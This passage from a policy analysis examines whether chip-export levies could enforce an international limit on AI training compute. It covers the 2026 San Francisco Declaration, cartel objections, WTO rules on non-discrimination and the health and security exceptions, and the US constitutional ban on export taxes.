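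Taiwan and South Korea might find it easier to stop paying refunds than to announce a new tax on an ally. But they would still face American pressure to pay. They would also keep only $6 billion on a million accelerators, which would not deter a government that valued control at $1 trillion.

Finally, the levy could take effect only once every country that controls a chokepoint had joined. No small supplier would then have to confront a major power alone, and buyers could not turn to a supplier outside the agreement. However, any one supplier could prevent the agreement from starting. This condition would also not help if the United States joined, let the levy take effect and broke the limit later.

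A country that withdrew could also lose its AI chip clusters. Under the MIRI team's proposal, it would have 12 months to help neutralise them. That would hurt far more than a levy, but a country that had decided to race might refuse.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Some of the countries needed for a levy have begun to coordinate. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative that began in December 2025. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia.

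| Country | What it controls | Signed on 15 November? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, software and equipment | Yes |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Yes |
| Taiwan | Advanced chip manufacturing | No |
| Netherlands | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | No |
| China | Its own AI chips, and rare earths | No |

The two most important gaps on the American side, Taiwan and the Netherlands, may be possible to fill. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration a week after the others.

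The signatories plan five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. They also agreed on which kinds of technology to protect, which could help them define what to tax. A related American project might help collect the tax. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system that would verify sensitive cargo and flag suspicious shipments, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm by 17 November that anyone had received the money.

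But the declaration is political and does not itself create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its purpose is also close to the opposite of limiting compute. Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the signing, said at the Hudson Institute that "we will win the AI race" and presented Pax Silica as part of that effort. The group could provide the customs cooperation that a levy needs, but its members have not agreed to restrain their own training, and the United States has given them no reason to think it would accept a penalty from them.

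### Would it be a cartel?

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, already calls the group "an exclusive small circle" and accuses it of blockading the AI supply chain. India's membership makes the group less of a rich countries' club than that phrase suggests, but most of the world would still be buying from it.

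A levy would make the accusation of acting like a cartel more serious, because members that taxed chip exports and spent the revenue at home would be raising prices for outsiders and keeping the proceeds, as cartels do. A poor country with no frontier developers could end up paying wealthy governments for protection from a danger that those governments' own companies created.

The levy would differ from an ordinary cartel if members kept to the limit themselves and exempted any country that accepted it. An independent body would have to judge compliance, as with deposits. Members could also pay the revenue into a fund for poorer countries. This would address much of the objection, but members would lose one of the few benefits they get from imposing the levy, which would make the threat less credible.

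## Would trade law allow the levy?

Countries that had to pay the levy could also challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Taxing only countries outside a compute agreement would break the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, which bars members from discriminating between their trading partners. The countries charging the levy would therefore need an exception, and none of the existing ones fits perfectly. The United States has a further problem, because its constitution forbids taxes on exports.

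### Equal treatment for exports

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods among the WTO's 166 members. Its Article XI forbids members to restrict exports with bans, quotas or licences but exempts "duties, taxes or other charges", so it leaves more room for a levy than for a refusal to sell.

Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the obstacle. The WTO's guide to the treaty, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, explains that a country that gives one trading partner better terms must immediately give all WTO members the same terms. The rule applies to export charges as well as import tariffs, since the text in *GATT 1947 (Edited)* also covers charges on goods "destined for any other country". If South Korea sold memory chips to Japan untaxed but charged Brazil 25 percent for staying outside the compute agreement, Brazil could complain.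 Iran and North Korea couldn't challenge such a charge because they don't belong to the WTO.

| Measure against outsiders | GATT rule it would break |
|---|---|
| Ban on chip exports | Article XI |
| Cap on chip exports, with auctioned licences | Article XI |
| Export tax on sales to outsiders only | Article I |
| Tax on all chips, with refunds only in complying countries | Article I |
| The same export tax on sales to every country | None, for most exporters |

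China is one of the exporters bound by a stricter rule on export taxes. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to abolish these taxes on everything except 84 listed products, and chips are not on the list. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that China could not use GATT's general exceptions to justify breaking this promise. If China joined a compute agreement and taxed Huawei's chip exports to countries outside it, China would have fewer defences than other members.

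### Does the levy protect life?

Article XX lists purposes that can justify breaking other GATT rules. The one closest to the purpose of a compute limit is protecting human life or health. Members would have to show that the levy was necessary for this purpose, and a complaining country could suggest alternatives that restricted trade less.

The Appellate Body interpreted this exception generously in 2001, when it upheld a French ban on asbestos. It said a government could rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That would help members of a compute agreement, since experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. But asbestos had already killed many people, and the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast. Members would also have to explain why, if they consider the chips dangerous, they tax them rather than ban their sale.

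Even a necessary measure fails if members apply it with "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". Brazil lost a case on this point in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres because disease-carrying mosquitoes breed in the water that discarded tyres collect, but it exempted its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc. The Appellate Body accepted the health argument but rejected the exemption, which had nothing to do with health. A chip levy would have the same weakness if the United States exempted a friendly government that had not accepted the compute limit.

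A dispute over shrimp shows how members might meet the condition. The United States barred shrimp from countries that didn't make their fishing fleets protect sea turtles. It lost the case in 1998, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially its own rules and had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporters. It then agreed to accept other methods that worked equally well and made a serious effort to negotiate with the remaining exporters. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

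By the same reasoning, members of a compute agreement should negotiate with outsiders before taxing them, and should exempt any country that limits training just as strictly without signing the treaty. They could probably still insist on inspecting that country, because nobody could confirm its limit otherwise. Members that ignored the limit themselves, or kept the revenue for their own chip industries, would find it much harder to show that the levy's purpose was safety.

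### Is the levy a security measure?

Governments usually defend chip controls under Article XXI, which lets a country take action "it considers necessary" for its essential security. The action must fall into one of a few categories. The two that could apply to chips are trade that supplies a military establishment and action taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

A WTO panel first interpreted these words in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory. Russia argued that each country could decide for itself whether the exception applied. The panel disagreed, according to the ruling reproduced in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025). It held that a panel must check whether an emergency exists, and that an emergency means something like armed conflict, a serious risk of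 it, or a grave crisis in or around a country, not an ordinary political or economic dispute.

Governments have much more freedom in an emergency. They can choose which security interests to protect, as long as they do so in good faith and the measure could plausibly protect them. Russia met this test because the United Nations General Assembly had recognised that its dispute with Ukraine involved armed conflict. The further a situation is from war, the more a government has to explain.

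In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the United States' security defence of its duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. It found that the duties exceeded the rates the United States had promised and did not meet the emergency requirement (WTO, 2022). Kim (2025) reads the panels' decisions as limiting the security exception to war or a complete break in relations, and argues that American subsidies for chip factories would not qualify. This reading is narrower than the 2019 panel's wording, which also covers heightened tension.

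A levy on a rival caught secretly training a model with military uses would have a reasonable chance under the security exception, but a levy on a peaceful country that wanted chips for its hospitals would probably fail. The exception is therefore most useful against major powers, while a moderate levy is more likely to influence small importers.

Article XXI also protects actions countries take to fulfil their duties under the United Nations Charter. The Security Council could create such a duty by ordering all states to tax or restrict chip sales to countries outside the agreement. The United States and China could propose this together, but Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes and would have to let the resolution pass. If one of these five countries later broke the limit, it could veto any order against itself.

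### What a ruling would be worth

In December 2022, China requested WTO consultations over American chip controls, accusing the United States of breaking several parts of GATT (Jaffe 2026). The United States maintains that no panel can review a security measure. After the steel rulings, the US trade office said that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" such decisions (USTR 2022).

The United States can also stop a ruling from becoming final by appealing it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. When the United States appealed the steel rulings, it put those cases on hold indefinitely, as the law firm Wiley explains in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. It could do the same with a ruling against a chip levy.

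Other members would be more exposed to a legal challenge, because the European Union, Japan and China have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. If China stayed outside a compute agreement and the EU taxed sales of ASML's machines to China, China could pursue a case against the tax to a final decision.

Trade law also requires outsiders to win a case and get the WTO's permission before they retaliate by suspending their own trade promises. This rule would help a levy if outsiders followed it, because in the economic models immediate retaliation makes it much harder to build a club. But an angry outsider might retaliate without waiting for a ruling, as China did when it put duties on American goods in response to the steel tariffs. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* reports that the United States won its case against those duties.

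### Rented computing and the lapsed moratorium

Rented computing comes under another WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its equal-treatment rule protects foreign services and the companies that supply them, but not foreign customers. If the United States taxed Amazon for renting chips to a Malaysian bank, the tax would fall on an American supplier, so Malaysia would have little basis for a complaint. Members may therefore have more freedom to tax rented computing than to tax chips. But if they taxed computing that their own companies rented from data centres in outside countries, they would be discriminating against foreign suppliers and would need one of the GATS exceptions, which resemble those in GATT.

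From 1998 until March 2026, WTO members also had a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. It expired at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. The United States wanted to extend it for nearly five years, while Brazil and Turkey would accept only two, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026). It had still not been renewed in October, after another meeting ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

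The moratorium was a political promise that no country could enforce through a WTO case. Governments also disagreed about whether it covered only the signal that carries a film, for example, or the film as well. Either way, it concerned duties on cross-border transmissions, so it probably never prevented members from taxing their own cloud companies.

Its expiry matters more for another penalty, a duty on AI services that a relocated developer sells from outside the agreement to customers in member countries. Members could now charge this duty, but they would have to work out where a service came from, what it was worth and when it crossed the border. No WTO member had charged such a duty by the time Jose wrote, partly because of these difficulties.

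Many countries have also promised not to impose these duties. A group of 67 WTO members plans to apply an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans them among its parties. Another group of 23 made a similar promise to one another in May. Jose points out that the second promise lacks the usual exceptions in trade agreements, so a government bound by it might be unable to justify a duty on security or public health grounds.

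Several countries have made the same permanent commitment in recent tariff deals with the United States. If the United States broke a compute limit, those countries could not put duties on American AI services without breaking their deals as well.

### America's ban on export taxes

The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court applies this rule strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo, although the rate was only 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match their use of it.

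The government's 15 percent share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chips sold to China was hard to reconcile with this rule. Processing a licence costs far less than 15 percent of a large chip order, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 prohibits fees for licence applications. The government's best defence was that the companies had agreed to pay, so the payment was not a tax. Neither company had much reason to sue, because both wanted the licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

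The 25 percent tariff on Taiwanese-made H200s was not formally an export tax, because the government collected it when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. A challenger could still call it an export tax in disguise, because chips that stay in the United States are mostly exempt. The government also can't use this method to tax chips made entirely in the United States, so the more chip production the tariff attracts, the fewer exports it can cover.

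An import tariff also conflicts with the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, in which the United States and dozens of other WTO members promised to charge no import duties on semiconductors and computers from any WTO member. A 25 percent tariff breaks that promise unless the security exception covers it, and the steel ruling suggests that it might not. As the exporter, Taiwan would have the clearest right to complain, even though Chinese buyers bear much of the cost.

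The agreement does not limit export taxes, but the US Constitution bans them. An import tariff would be constitutional, but an export tax would fit US trade commitments better. A compute treaty could not remove the ban, because treaties can't override the Constitution. Taiwan and South Korea could tax their exports without facing either obstacle, although they would still have to justify treating outsiders differently.

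### Old exceptions or new rules

Nordhaus thought it unwise to squeeze his penalty tariff into the existing exceptions, because people would doubt its legitimacy and it might not last. He proposed "climate amendments" to national and international trade law that would allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. He also saw value in the difficulty of passing them, because it would show that governments regarded climate change as an especially grave threat and would not use trade penalties for every good cause.

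The difficulty of amending WTO rules could defeat a compute levy. Every WTO member must accept a change to Article I, including countries that plan to stay outside the agreement. Adding an exception elsewhere in GATT would need only two-thirds of members, but it would bind only those that accepted it, so outsiders could still complain. Mavroidis and Tarr's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* notes that the two WTO amendments passed so far took about twenty years to become law. If an amendment for the levy took that long, Chinese chipmakers could catch up before it took effect.

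Mavroidis and Tarr's 2026 proposal relies on existing law instead. Club members would put high tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive goods traded with outsiders, and a surcharge of up to 10 percent on most other imports from them. Members could cut emissions by any method, which answers the objection in the shrimp case. Mavroidis and Tarr expect a WTO panel to approve the club, though they admit it raises unsettled questions.

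A chip levy could copy much of this design, but its legal defence would be weaker. Mavroidis and Tarr rely partly on an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which a WTO panel has applied to limits on greenhouse gases. AI training does not use up a comparable resource, so a compute agreement would have to rely on the exceptions for protecting life and security.

A waiver would be quicker than an amendment. WTO members can suspend a rule in exceptional circumstances with a three-quarters majority, though in practice they decide by consensus. In 2003 they granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. The waiver allowed participating countries to refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, which is close to what a compute agreement would need. A waiver for advanced chips could be harder to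 get, because many governments might defend their access to them, while few had reason to defend the trade in conflict diamonds.

Members could also try to bring a separate agreement into the WTO. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, such an agreement binds only the countries that have accepted it, so it could not take away outsiders' right to equal treatment. Adding one also requires consensus. Some members are still blocking the e-commerce agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). It also reports that the United States wants to reform the equal-treatment rule itself. Such a reform could make a levy on outsiders easier to defend, but it could do the same for many other kinds of discrimination.

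The compute treaty could settle part of the problem without the WTO. Its parties could agree that any of them caught breaking the limit would pay the levy and would not challenge it at the WTO. They could make this promise binding for several years after a country withdrew. A WTO panel might still hear a complaint, because the Appellate Body said in 2015 that members should normally change their WTO rights through the organisation's own procedures. But a country that brought such a case would be breaking the compute treaty.

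A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a country that never signed would not be bound by any such clause and would keep all its WTO rights, even though a levy is best suited to dealing with this kind of defector. The legal risk would shrink as more countries joined and fewer were left to complain. No country brought a GATT case against the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, and almost every possible complainant eventually joined the treaty.
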